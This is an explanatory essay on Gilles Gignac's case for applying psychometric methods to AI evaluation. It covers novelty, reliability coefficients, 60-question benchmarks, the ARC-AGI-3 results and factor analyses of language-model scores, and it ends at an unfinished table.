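# Gilles Gignac's case for applying psychometrics to AI evaluation

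## What Gignac proposes and why he asks for novel tasks

Gilles Gignac is a psychologist at the University of Western Australia who studies human intelligence and the tests that measure it. Since 2024 he has argued, first with Eva Szodorai of Curtin University and then with David Ilić, that researchers should test AI systems with the methods psychologists developed for testing people. Developers mostly compare their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) complained that even the makers of the newest benchmarks seemed unaware of the properties a psychologist would check first. They called for a discipline of "AI metrics", an equivalent of psychometrics for machines.

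### The psychologist's tools

Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental abilities and traits with tests. It measures constructs, which are properties that researchers cannot observe directly and instead infer from performance. Intelligence, anxiety and self-esteem are constructs, and Gignac and Szodorai also count energy in physics as one.

A good test of a construct is both reliable and valid. Reliability is how consistent or precise the scores are. On a reliable IQ test, a person who scores 100 this week would score close to 100 next week. Validity is how far a score justifies the way people interpret it. A test can be reliable without being valid. If an English vocabulary test were used to measure reasoning in a class of recent immigrants, it would rank them in much the same order every week, but the ranking would mostly reflect how long each of them had studied English.

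People who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on spatial, memory and number tests. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and the average correlation between two tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could account for a whole table of such correlations. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *i* is

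x_i = λ_i g + u_i

Here g is a general factor common to all the tests, λ_i (the "loading") is how strongly test *i* depends on it, and u_i is the part specific to that test. If all scores are in standard units and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* is λ_i × λ_j. Two tests with loadings of 0.7 would correlate at 0.49, which is about the correlation found in human scores. Across many IQ batteries, g accounts for 35 to 50% of the differences in people's scores.

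The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model arranges human abilities in three layers, with narrow abilities such as induction or memory span at the bottom, 17 broad ones such as fluid reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and g at the top. Some theorists keep the broad abilities and do without g, and others prefer a network of narrow skills that influence one another. Gignac and Szodorai recommend the model, or some variant of it, to computer scientists as a guide to what to test. They place HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a system picks the most likely continuation of a scene, under fluid reasoning, and WinoGrande under reading and writing. They base these placements on what the questions appear to test and offer no data to show that the placements hold for machines.

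### What the definitions require

In 1986, two psychologists asked about two dozen experts to define intelligence and received about as many definitions. Gignac and Szodorai propose another, which they hope psychology and AI research can share. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to do the same through computational algorithms. Because such abstract definitions are of little use to test designers, they also define intelligence operationally as the maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring.

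"Maximal capacity" means the best a test-taker can do, as opposed to what it usually does. Many intelligent people do not usually think hard; the correlation between intelligence and typical intellectual engagement is only about 0.45. Maximal capacity is harder to define for AI than Gignac and Szodorai acknowledge, because the best a model can do depends on how long it may reason, what it may remember and what software surrounds it, all of which the tester chooses.

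Gignac's most important requirement is that the task be novel. The test-taker must have had no exposure to it, and ideally should not even know what type of question is coming.

"Standardized" means that the tester gives everyone the same instructions and follows the same procedure, so that results can be compared. Gignac and Szodorai found AI research lax about this because developers choose their own settings for the same benchmark, which can change the result considerably. "Veridical scoring" means judging answers by objective criteria that experts agree on. Their example is a multiple-choice question on the meaning of "ambiguous". Most benchmarks come with an answer key, so AI research meets this condition more easily than the others.

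AI metrics is the discipline that would be responsible for this work. Gignac and Szodorai treat a computer scientist's dataset as the equivalent of a psychologist's bank of test questions, and define an AI test as a systematic procedure for assessing and comparing artificial systems. They also want evidence that the scores are reliable and, ideally, that they predict something useful outside the test. Most people use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a human level of ability, but Gignac and Szodorai would redefine it as the variance that AI systems' scores on many tasks share.

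The requirement of novelty distinguishes Gignac and Szodorai's definition from that of the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed in 2007 that intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Gignac and Szodorai find this close to their own view but object that it doesn't require the goals to be new, leaves out maximal capacity, and names no mechanism. The objection about new goals is sound, because on a literal reading a system would count as intelligent even if its builders had trained it on every environment in the test. The objection about mechanism seems to make no practical difference, since no test score depends on whether the definition contains the words "computational algorithms".

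The AI researcher François Chollet had already raised the problem of practice in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he wrote that unlimited prior knowledge or training data allow experimenters to "buy" as much skill as they like. A human's skill at chess is evidence of intelligence because the human must have learned the game with a general mind, which a chess program does not do. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, relative to a system's built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation.

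Gignac and Szodorai reply that learning is a small part of human ability, just one of the 17 broad abilities. They cite inspection time, the shortest glimpse a person needs to tell which of two lines is longer, typically about 45 milliseconds. The task requires almost no knowledge and no learning, yet inspection time correlates with complex abilities at about −0.50, meaning that people with shorter times tend to perform better. This looks right as a description of people, but Chollet's version has a practical advantage for AI. Gignac and Szodorai want to exclude earlier exposure, whereas Chollet wants to account for how much there was, which is at least conceivable for a system trained on much of the internet.

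### Intelligence, achievement and expertise

Gignac asks for novel tasks because psychologists distinguish intelligence from achievement and expertise in people. Achievement is what a person has made of their potential in one domain through instruction or practice. School exams, the American bar exam and medical licensing tests all measure achievement. Expertise is exceptionally high performance after very long practice. Intelligence helps with both, but it shares less than half of its variance with academic achievement, so a score for one cannot be used as a measure of the other.

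Much of the human evidence comes from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of 36 puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rules behind a pattern of shapes and finds the missing piece. Bors and Vigneau (2003) gave the test to the same people three times, about 45 days apart, and on average they answered two more questions correctly in later sittings. Lozano and Revuelta (2020) looked for signs that repeated sittings taught people the underlying rules and found no gain in ability, only greater familiarity with the format. Hayes and colleagues (2015) tracked eye movements and traced most of the improvement to better test-taking strategy.

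Digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat after one hearing, is a much more dramatic example. A typical adult manages about seven. Chase and Ericsson (1982) described two students who reached 68 and 82 after some 250 hours of practice, and the first reached 106 after another 350 hours. Such gains don't transfer to other tasks. Norris and colleagues (2019) found that digit practice did not improve memory for letters, and that practice with digits on a screen did not even help with digits read aloud. A psychologist who tested only such a student's digit span, without knowing about the practice, would conclude that their memory was ten times the normal size and would be wrong about almost everything else they predicted about it.

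Gignac and Szodorai think that AI developers routinely invite this mistake. They cite a 2022 review by Małkiński and Mańdziuk of systems that solve Raven-type puzzles. Developers train these systems on puzzles of the same type, and find the 60 items of the standard edition too few for training. Another example is a program that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2004. It solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving pieces between pegs, using problem-solving procedures that its programmer had supplied, whereas a human test-taker has to come up with the strategy alone. Large language models also have a problem with leakage, in which test material accidentally gets into the training data. Anybody can download many of the benchmarks, while publishers of the Wechsler IQ scales restrict who may see the questions.

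They concluded in April 2024 that the evidence favoured artificial achievement (their term for performance that reflects training on the tested material), and perhaps artificial expertise in some cases, over artificial intelligence. They were judging the systems of the day, when GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 were current, and they hedged the claim with wording such as "debatable" and "many AI systems". Their evidence was uneven even then. The clearest cases were specialised networks and a twenty-year-old program, which hardly anyone considered generally intelligent. For large language models, which the debate was actually about, they could point mainly to the risk of leakage, and they had no estimate of how much of any model's score came from it.

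### Novelty comes in degrees

A strict novelty condition would rule out much of human intelligence testing. Most adults have seen the word "ambiguous" before they take a vocabulary test, and four of the broad abilities in the CHC model consist of acquired knowledge. In practice, human testers require only that people have not seen the test's items or drilled on that kind of item, though years of schooling have prepared them in a general way. Gignac and Szodorai use this weaker condition when they remark that the Woodcock-Johnson, a well-known achievement battery, would be better described as an IQ test because people may not have trained specifically on its content. A language model that answers a newly written question in a familiar subject would also meet the weaker condition, though it would fail the strict one, as would most people.

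Much therefore depends on how closely a model's training resembled the test, but the leading developers rarely publish their training data. An examiner can ask a person whether they have taken Raven's before, but there is no equivalent for a model. The digit-span studies suggest a check that doesn't require access to the training data, which is to see whether a gain spreads to other tasks. If a model improves on one sort of puzzle but not on a different sort, practice is the likely explanation.

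### ARC-AGI-3, a test built for novelty

ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of benchmarks that Chollet began, comes closer than most to the strict condition. It is a set of small video games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, write that the player receives a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions at each step, but no rules, list of objects or stated goal. Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, counted 135 environments with about 1,000 levels, and human testers solved every environment at the first attempt. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation that runs the benchmark, keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

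The score rewards economy. It compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number taken by people who are new to the game, and according to Harvey it squares the ratio. If a person needs *h* actions for a level and the system needs *a*, the system earns

score = min(1, (h/a)²)

so that 100 steps where a person took 10 are worth 1%.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, but those results are now out of date. The table lists later scores on the hidden games from Zeng and colleagues (July), ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September), and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026* (December).

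| Date (2026) | Model | Official harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, stores its notes and sends its moves back to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect result to the harness. Chollet had made a more general complaint in March that when a model runs inside elaborate scaffolding, the intelligence belongs to the humans who built the scaffolding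 and the model merely executes.

That is a fair objection to some harnesses. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. By their own measurement, it reached about 99% on the public games with no change to the models. People supplied the method, much as Schmidhuber did for the Tower of Hanoi. But the objection looks weak against an adapter that contains nothing about the games and only lets a model keep its own train of thought, since no psychologist would wipe an examinee's memory between moves. Gignac's definition includes both standardized testing and maximal capacity. The official harness provides the first, and the adapters come nearer to the second. As long as every provider needs a different adapter, a tester has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

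The test is no longer strictly novel. Sample games are public, a prize competition has been running since March, and every developer knows the format. The history of the previous edition, ARC-AGI-2, is a warning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, records that the winning entry relied heavily on synthetic training data to reach 24.03%. The winning score a year later was 91.25%. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that got 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A network that small has little room for general knowledge, so it presumably gained skill at these specific puzzles from training data, in the way Chollet described.

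The human studies do not settle how to interpret a climb from under 1% to 81% in nine months. Repeated sittings of Raven's added only a couple of questions out of 36, so familiarity alone seems too small a cause, but practice alone raised digit span more than tenfold. ARC Prize's observations of GPT-6 Astra at play suggest real ability. The model turned each game's mechanics into logical rules, invented a shorthand to track the state, and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That looks much more like working out an unfamiliar game than recalling a known one. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive, denied that success on the benchmark proves AGI, and said the key question is how robust the capability is. The digit-span result raises the same question. Answering it would require testing the same models on a new kind of unfamiliar task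 before their developers could prepare for it. ARC Prize plans a fourth edition for early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas, and the first scores on it will be more informative than later ones.

### Problems without a known answer

Unsolved mathematical problems gave AI models another kind of novel task in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, and Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. In December the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence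 solved the invariant subspace problem?*, described a counterexample by Claude showing that at least one bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps no nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument.

No model can have memorised an answer that did not exist. Where a proof checker has verified every step, the scoring is more veridical than in any IQ test. The methods may have been familiar to the models, which have trained on enormous amounts of mathematics, but mathematicians also train for years, and nobody calls a new theorem mere achievement for that reason. Research requires both expertise and the ability to deal with the unfamiliar. The verdict of "artificial achievement", whatever its merits in April 2024, therefore does not fit models that settle questions their training data left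 open.

None of this is a standardized test, however. Developers choose the problems and how much computing to spend on each, and failed attempts seldom make the news. OpenAI's October batch comes closest because the total number of problems is known. Counting partial progress, the success rate was 372 out of roughly 4,000, or about 9%. Even so, that percentage can't be used to rank models or mathematicians, because no other model or group of mathematicians has worked through the same list under the same conditions.

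It also leaves open how far the ability extends. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) begins with the puzzle that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an open conjecture but did badly at simple games that people finish the first time they see them. Its score tripled when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense its history. The low score may have been a bad measurement, or mathematical skill may come with less general ability in a machine than in a person. A list of theorems, however good, is the wrong kind of evidence for testing the second possibility.

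## Reliability, validity and shorter benchmarks

IQ test publishers report a reliability coefficient for every subtest. Gignac and Szodorai attribute the neglect of these coefficients in AI testing to the field's youth. This is easy to fix, because anyone can compute the coefficients once enough models have taken a test.

### How reliability is estimated

Because people remember questions, psychologists usually estimate a test's consistency from a single sitting instead of giving it twice. Coefficient alpha compares how much total scores vary with how much they would vary if the questions were unrelated. It approaches 1 when the same test-takers keep getting questions right, which spreads the totals far apart, and is near 0 when success on one question doesn't predict success on the next. Alpha is exact only when every question depends equally on whatever the test measures. Coefficient omega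 drops that assumption and uses factor analysis to estimate how strongly each question depends on the common factor, then calculates how much of the variance in total scores comes from that factor.

Longer tests are more reliable because lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test with reliability r becomes m times as long, with more questions of the same kind, its new reliability is

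r_new = m r / (1 + (m − 1) r)

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.70 gives 1.40/1.70, or 0.82. For a shortened test, m is a fraction.

Tests given to language models have very high reliability coefficients. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), reported a median of 0.97 for 12 tests taken by 591 models. Subtests of the Wechsler adult scale average 0.88 in the manual and probably 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Ilić and Gignac point out that models have no moods, don't tire and can answer hundreds of questions. The median test in their study had 300 questions.

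Test length does not fully explain the differences in reliability. Two tests in the battery are similarly short, with 44 questions on European history and 51 on elementary mathematics, but the history test has an alpha of 0.96 and the mathematics test 0.74. The history scores were far more spread out, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points against 11 for mathematics. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not error, so it rises when the test-takers differ more, and the 591 models differed widely. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.96 in a group this varied, and a researcher then gives it to a few leading models whose scores are only a third as widely spread. With the same amount of error, the reliability falls to 1 − 0.04 × 9 = 0.64. A reliability figure should therefore be reported with a description of the models tested.

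### Settings, wording and repeated attempts

Alpha and omega also do not capture error from how the tester runs the test. Developers' differing settings can change scores a great deal, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, even though Gignac and Szodorai say that in principle nothing should be easier than testing a computer program in a standard way. Ilić and Gignac largely avoided this problem by taking all their scores from one public repository, Hugging Face, but their coefficients therefore cannot show how much the scores would change under other settings.

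*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a research review, distinguishes two kinds of reliability. The first is whether a test ranks a population of models consistently, and the second is whether a single model gives the same answers when a researcher rephrases the questions or reorders the options. Models often reach an alpha above 0.8 on multiple-choice personality tests but still answer inconsistently after such changes. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a study by Coda-Forno and colleagues in which only six of 12 models answered an anxiety test with acceptable consistency across alternate forms and shuffled answers.

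Personality tests have no right answers, so a model may have less reason to be consistent on them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistency on questions that have right answers and that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of the 544 questions belongs to a family of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

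Part of that drop is expected from repetition alone, because a model with an independent 97% chance of success on every try gets four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The choice of questions also contributed, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. The result therefore does not measure how often models fail easy questions in general. It does show that a reliability coefficient can miss inconsistency on individual questions. A model could score 97% every time it took the exam but miss a different 3% of the questions each time, so its total would be perfectly stable even though its answer to any given question could change from right to wrong.

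Gignac defines intelligence as maximal capacity. By that definition these lapses hardly matter, because the top five models reached 100% when one success in four was enough. The 85.8% figure is more useful for deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised.

### Three benchmarks cut to about 60 questions each

Human intelligence tests typically have 15 to 60 questions. Gignac and Ilić (2025), in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks*, argued that AI benchmarks need no more than that. They used the results of the same 591 models on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K (school math word problems). These benchmarks contain 12,628 questions altogether in the versions Gignac and Ilić had used a year earlier.

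*Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* then chose questions by the standard procedures for building human tests. These procedures keep questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones, usually measured by the correlation between answering the question correctly and the total score. A question that good models miss as often as bad ones only adds noise, and one that good models miss more often may have a wrong answer key. The paper kept 58 to 60 questions from each benchmark, about 1.4% of the total.

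Omega was 0.96 for the short version of WinoGrande and 0.99 for the other two. Scores on the short and full versions correlated at about 0.90. Model size, measured by the number of parameters, predicted the short scores slightly better than the full ones.

The study's abstract describes one group of 591 models and no second group held back for checking. If the study used the same models to select the questions and to test them, the coefficients are somewhat too high, because some questions will have looked good by luck. With 591 models, luck has little effect on any one question, but HellaSwag had 10,042 questions to choose from, and many of the models are probably built on the same few base models. A better check would be to select the questions using some families of models and compute omega on others.

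WinoGrande allows a rough estimate of what selection gained. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of all 1,267 questions at 0.99. For 60 questions drawn at random, m = 60/1,267 = 0.0474, and

r_60 = (0.0474 × 0.99) / (1 − 0.9526 × 0.99) ≈ 0.82

On this estimate, selection cut the share of error from 18% to 4%. But the 0.82 is sensitive to rounding, because when a long test's reliability is close to 1, a tiny change in it greatly changes the estimate for the short one. A rounded 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which puts the short test's reliability anywhere from 0.76 to 0.90.

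The published mean and spread narrow the range. An old formula known as Kuder-Richardson 21 gives a minimum for alpha from the number of questions k, the average proportion correct p and the standard deviation s:

α ≥ k/(k − 1) × (1 − p(1 − p)/(k s²))

With k = 1,267, p = 0.743 and s = 0.138, the minimum reliability is about 0.993, so 60 randomly chosen questions would have a reliability of at least 0.87. Selecting questions still helped, though less than the first estimate suggests.

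Choosing questions that agree with one another may not have brought the short test any closer to the full one. Random questions with a reliability of 0.87 should correlate with the full test at √(0.87/0.993), or about 0.94, while the selected questions correlated at about 0.90. The 0.90 is a rounded figure for all three benchmarks, so the difference may be small. Still, the selected questions could easily cover a narrower range of content. Or they may exaggerate differences among middling models, which would lower the correlation without changing the ranking much.

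### Item response theory and adaptive tests

Other researchers shorten benchmarks with item response theory, which models each answer instead of the total score. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates test-takers just below that difficulty from those just above it. The information a question provides is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. Even a well-written question therefore provides little information about a model that is almost certain to get it right.

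*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes two uses of this idea from 2025. Kipnis and colleagues reduced six benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 questions. Fluid Benchmarking, by Hofmann and colleagues, uses a model's answers so far to pick the most informative next question, so a model that is doing well gets harder ones. Gignac and Ilić's question sets are fixed. They chose the questions to separate models available in early 2024, and a leading model of late 2026 would presumably get nearly all of them right. An adaptive test can keep up with better models until it runs out of hard questions. But different models answer different questions, so comparing them depends on correct difficulty estimates, and a question that has leaked into training data is easier than its estimate.

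*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applied a four-parameter version to 11 benchmarks and found that many questions were contaminated and that leading models had similar scores near the top. Rankings based on the better questions agreed more closely with human preferences. Preferences are an imperfect standard, since people may like an answer for its style, but they come from outside the benchmark. Correlating a short benchmark with the full one provides no such outside check, so any flaws in the full benchmark carry over.

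### What the scores can justify

The correlation of 0.90 is evidence of concurrent validity, or agreement with an accepted measure of the same thing taken at the same time. The strength of that evidence depends on the accepted measure, and HellaSwag is a poor one. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) found ungrammatical questions, misleading prompts and equally correct answer options. When they removed the question or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler text, more than 65% of the models' predictions stayed the same. A model that picks the same ending without seeing the beginning is hardly reasoning about the scene. Yet Gignac and Szodorai classed HellaSwag as a test of fluid reasoning, and its short version has an omega of 0.99. Item selection will usually remove a question with a wrong answer key, but it will keep one that models can answer from the endings alone,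 as long as better models do so more often.

A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with another measure that theory links to the construct. Gignac and Ilić used the number of parameters as that measure. Larger models tend to perform better, but they can also memorise more of their training data, so scores on a test of pure recall would also correlate with size. The correlation therefore doesn't help to decide whether the benchmarks measure intelligence or achievement.

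Predictive validity is how well scores forecast performance outside the test. Much of IQ's practical importance comes from its ability to predict school results, income and even longevity. Gignac and Szodorai suggest that AI scores should predict contributions to science or human productivity, but admit that suitable criteria are hard to find.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models office tasks from the research group Epoch AI and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but on these tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) described an earlier round, with tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. They attributed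 the gap between benchmarks and real work partly to training aimed at the benchmarks and partly to benchmark makers' preference for tasks that are easy to grade.

One pair of models at one organisation is weak evidence about benchmarks in general. An index could predict work well across the whole range of models and still fail to distinguish between two at the top, for the same reason that a reliability of 0.96 can fall to 0.64. The result also depends on whose work the models are doing. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, although the model did badly at software engineering. A company choosing between these two models would learn little from the index and more from a trial on its own tasks.

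None of this meets Gignac's requirement of novelty. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K are public, and selecting 60 of their questions doesn't make those questions any less familiar to models. Leakage can even raise omega. If some models have trained on the questions and others have not, the first group will get nearly everything right, the questions will correlate strongly, and item selection will favour the ones that leaked most widely. Short tests do make novelty easier to achieve, because writing 60 new questions and keeping them secret takes much less work than writing 10,000. Gignac and Ilić also mention that short tests make it practical to create parallel forms, which are interchangeable versions of one test. A tester could save an unused form for each new generation of models.

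### The same test for people and machines

Gignac and Ilić hope that 60-question benchmarks will allow direct comparisons between humans and AI, since far more people would complete them than would answer 10,042 questions. After a summary of *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* appeared on an IQ-test maker's forum, readers there discussed the idea. One argued that a person and a model with the same score on a sound test of verbal reasoning have the same level of that ability, however each arrived at the answers. Another compared this to claiming that a calculator and a human both know mathematics because they produce the same answers.

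If a person and a model both solve 50 of 60 problems, they are equally good at those problems, and for some purposes that is all anyone needs to know. But psychologists use scores to infer much more. Someone who is quick at arithmetic will probably reason well about other things too, but we can't infer the same about a calculator from its perfect arithmetic. A century of correlations justifies the inference for people, and researchers would have to establish it separately for machines.

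Before psychologists compare two groups, they check for measurement invariance, which means that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly whichever group they belong to. The values of a and b in the item-response formula should therefore be the same for both groups. Otherwise, equal total scores can hide quite different abilities. Humanity's First Exam gives some reason to doubt that invariance holds between people and models, since models that do advanced mathematics fail questions that most people find easy, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* also mentions two studies in which the factors behind models' answers did not match those found in people.

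Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes further and calls it a category error to apply the CHC model to language models. The evidence is too confused to support this. Reddy reports that exact-match scores on acquired knowledge approached zero, but also that every model scored 100%. In the paper's own example, a model loses the mark for naming Paris as the capital of France in a full sentence because the answer key contains only the word "Paris", a problem that a better marking scheme would fix.

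A more promising approach is to start with a test designed for people. *PATCH Psychometrics AssisTed benChmarking of Large Language Models* (2024) combines item response theory with test-development expertise to measure proficiency in eighth-grade mathematics, instead of reworking existing AI benchmarks. When pupils have already answered the questions, researchers can see whether the ones pupils find hard are also hard for models. Researchers could make a similar check on the short forms by giving the 60 questions to a few hundred people, estimating each question's difficulty separately for people and models, and discarding those whose difficulty differs between the two groups. If only a handful were left, putting both groups on one scale would be of little use.

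## Factor analysis and the search for a general factor in AI

If AGI is the variance that AI systems' scores on different tests share, researchers can look for it with factor analysis, the method psychologists use to find g in people. Several groups have applied the method to language models. They agree that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but they disagree on how many factors there are and what a general factor would mean.

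### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The researcher correlates every pair of columns and then looks for loadings that would reproduce the correlations. Under the one-factor equation, x_i = λ_i g + u_i, two tests should correlate at the product of their loadings. Suppose tests A and B correlate at 0.72, A and C at 0.63, and B and C at 0.56. Then

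λ_A² = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81

The loading of A is therefore 0.9, which makes the loading of B 0.8 (0.72/0.9) and the loading of C 0.7 (0.63/0.9). A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. The shares are 81% for A, 64% for B and 49% for C, or about 65% on average.

A single factor can reproduce many sets of three correlations exactly, so a real check needs more tests. If a fourth test, D, has a loading of 0.6, it should correlate with C at 0.42. If the actual figure is 0.70, C and D have something in common beyond the general factor, and the researcher needs a second factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the general form as

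x = L f + e

where x is the list of one model's test scores, f is its scores on the factors, L is the table of loadings and e is whatever is left over.

Many AI researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance. It doesn't separate what the tests share from what is specific to each, so the first component captures more of the variance than the factor does. For tests A, B and C, the figures are 76% for the component and 65% for the factor.

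### AGI without a threshold

Gignac and Szodorai point out that psychologists find g among people of low, average and high ability, and that researchers have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans. No orangutan is near human level, yet some do better than others on all kinds of tests. By analogy, AGI could exist among weak AI systems as well as strong ones, and there is no threshold for a developer to cross. Nobody could detect AGI by testing one system, because a correlation requires several systems that differ. A single system can only score high or low on the factor, as a person can.

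This has little to do with human ability. For example, four models take two tests, and later versions of all four score 45 points higher on both.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 1, later | Test 2, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 55 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 75 | 80 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 85 | 95 |

The correlation between the tests is 0.98 both times, because it depends only on how far each score is from the average of its column. If people average 52 on both tests, every model has gone from below the human average to above it, but the factor is the same.

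Gignac's definition is consistent with psychology, but it doesn't address what people usually want to know about AGI. Judging whether AI can do a person's job requires knowing how high its scores are, and factor analysis discards that information at the first step. Gignac and Szodorai also call the statistical factor "AI metric g", a name less likely to mislead.

### Ilić and Gignac's 591 models

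In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face. Many of the models were slight variants of one another, so the researchers used a clustering program to remove near-duplicates. They next dropped models that had since disappeared from the site, and then those with the same parameter count and similar names, which left 591. The 12 tests were HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K and nine sets of questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects.

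All 66 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ilić and Gignac had predicted a general factor above four broad abilities from the CHC model: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge. Their model failed because it gave negative unexplained variance for two of the four abilities, which is impossible.

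Ilić and Gignac had classed HellaSwag as fluid reasoning, together with GSM8K and a set of elementary mathematics questions, but it correlated with those two at only 0.58 and 0.45. It correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had classed as reading. The lowest correlation in their table, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same MMLU subject, elementary mathematics. For these models, then, Gignac and Szodorai's placements of benchmarks in the CHC model do not match the correlations.

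Models with one or two factors also fitted poorly. Ilić and Gignac then tried a bifactor model, in which every test depends on a general factor and some tests also depend on a narrower factor unrelated to it:

x_i = λ_i g + γ_i s + u_i

Here s is the narrower factor, which covered the knowledge and reading tests, and γ_i is test i's loading on it. The model also allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained, and it fitted acceptably. The general factor's loadings averaged 0.81, and the highest, 0.96, belonged to a mathematics test. The squared loadings add up to 7.87, so the general factor accounted for 7.87/12, or 65.6%, of the variance. Omega hierarchical, the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the general factor alone, was 0.94. In human test batteries it is usually in the mid to high 0.80s.

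Scores on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. They rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Correlations this high make a strong general factor hard to avoid, but the rest of the structure is less certain. Ilić and Gignac adopted the bifactor model after others had failed, and added one of its three extra links because the software's diagnostics suggested it. They got similar results with two other samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 AI models, but all three samples came from the same pool, so this was not an independent replication.

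They named the factor "artificial general ability" because they regarded the debate over artificial achievement as unsettled, and because they expected true AGI to appear across both verbal and spatial tests, while their battery had no spatial ones. In their conclusion, they left open whether the factor represented general intelligence or general achievement.

### Why the number of factors differs

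*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in an earlier generation of models, including several versions of GPT-3. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) reported one large component and perhaps a second. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, though only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed a larger group of models and found a single factor.

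| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
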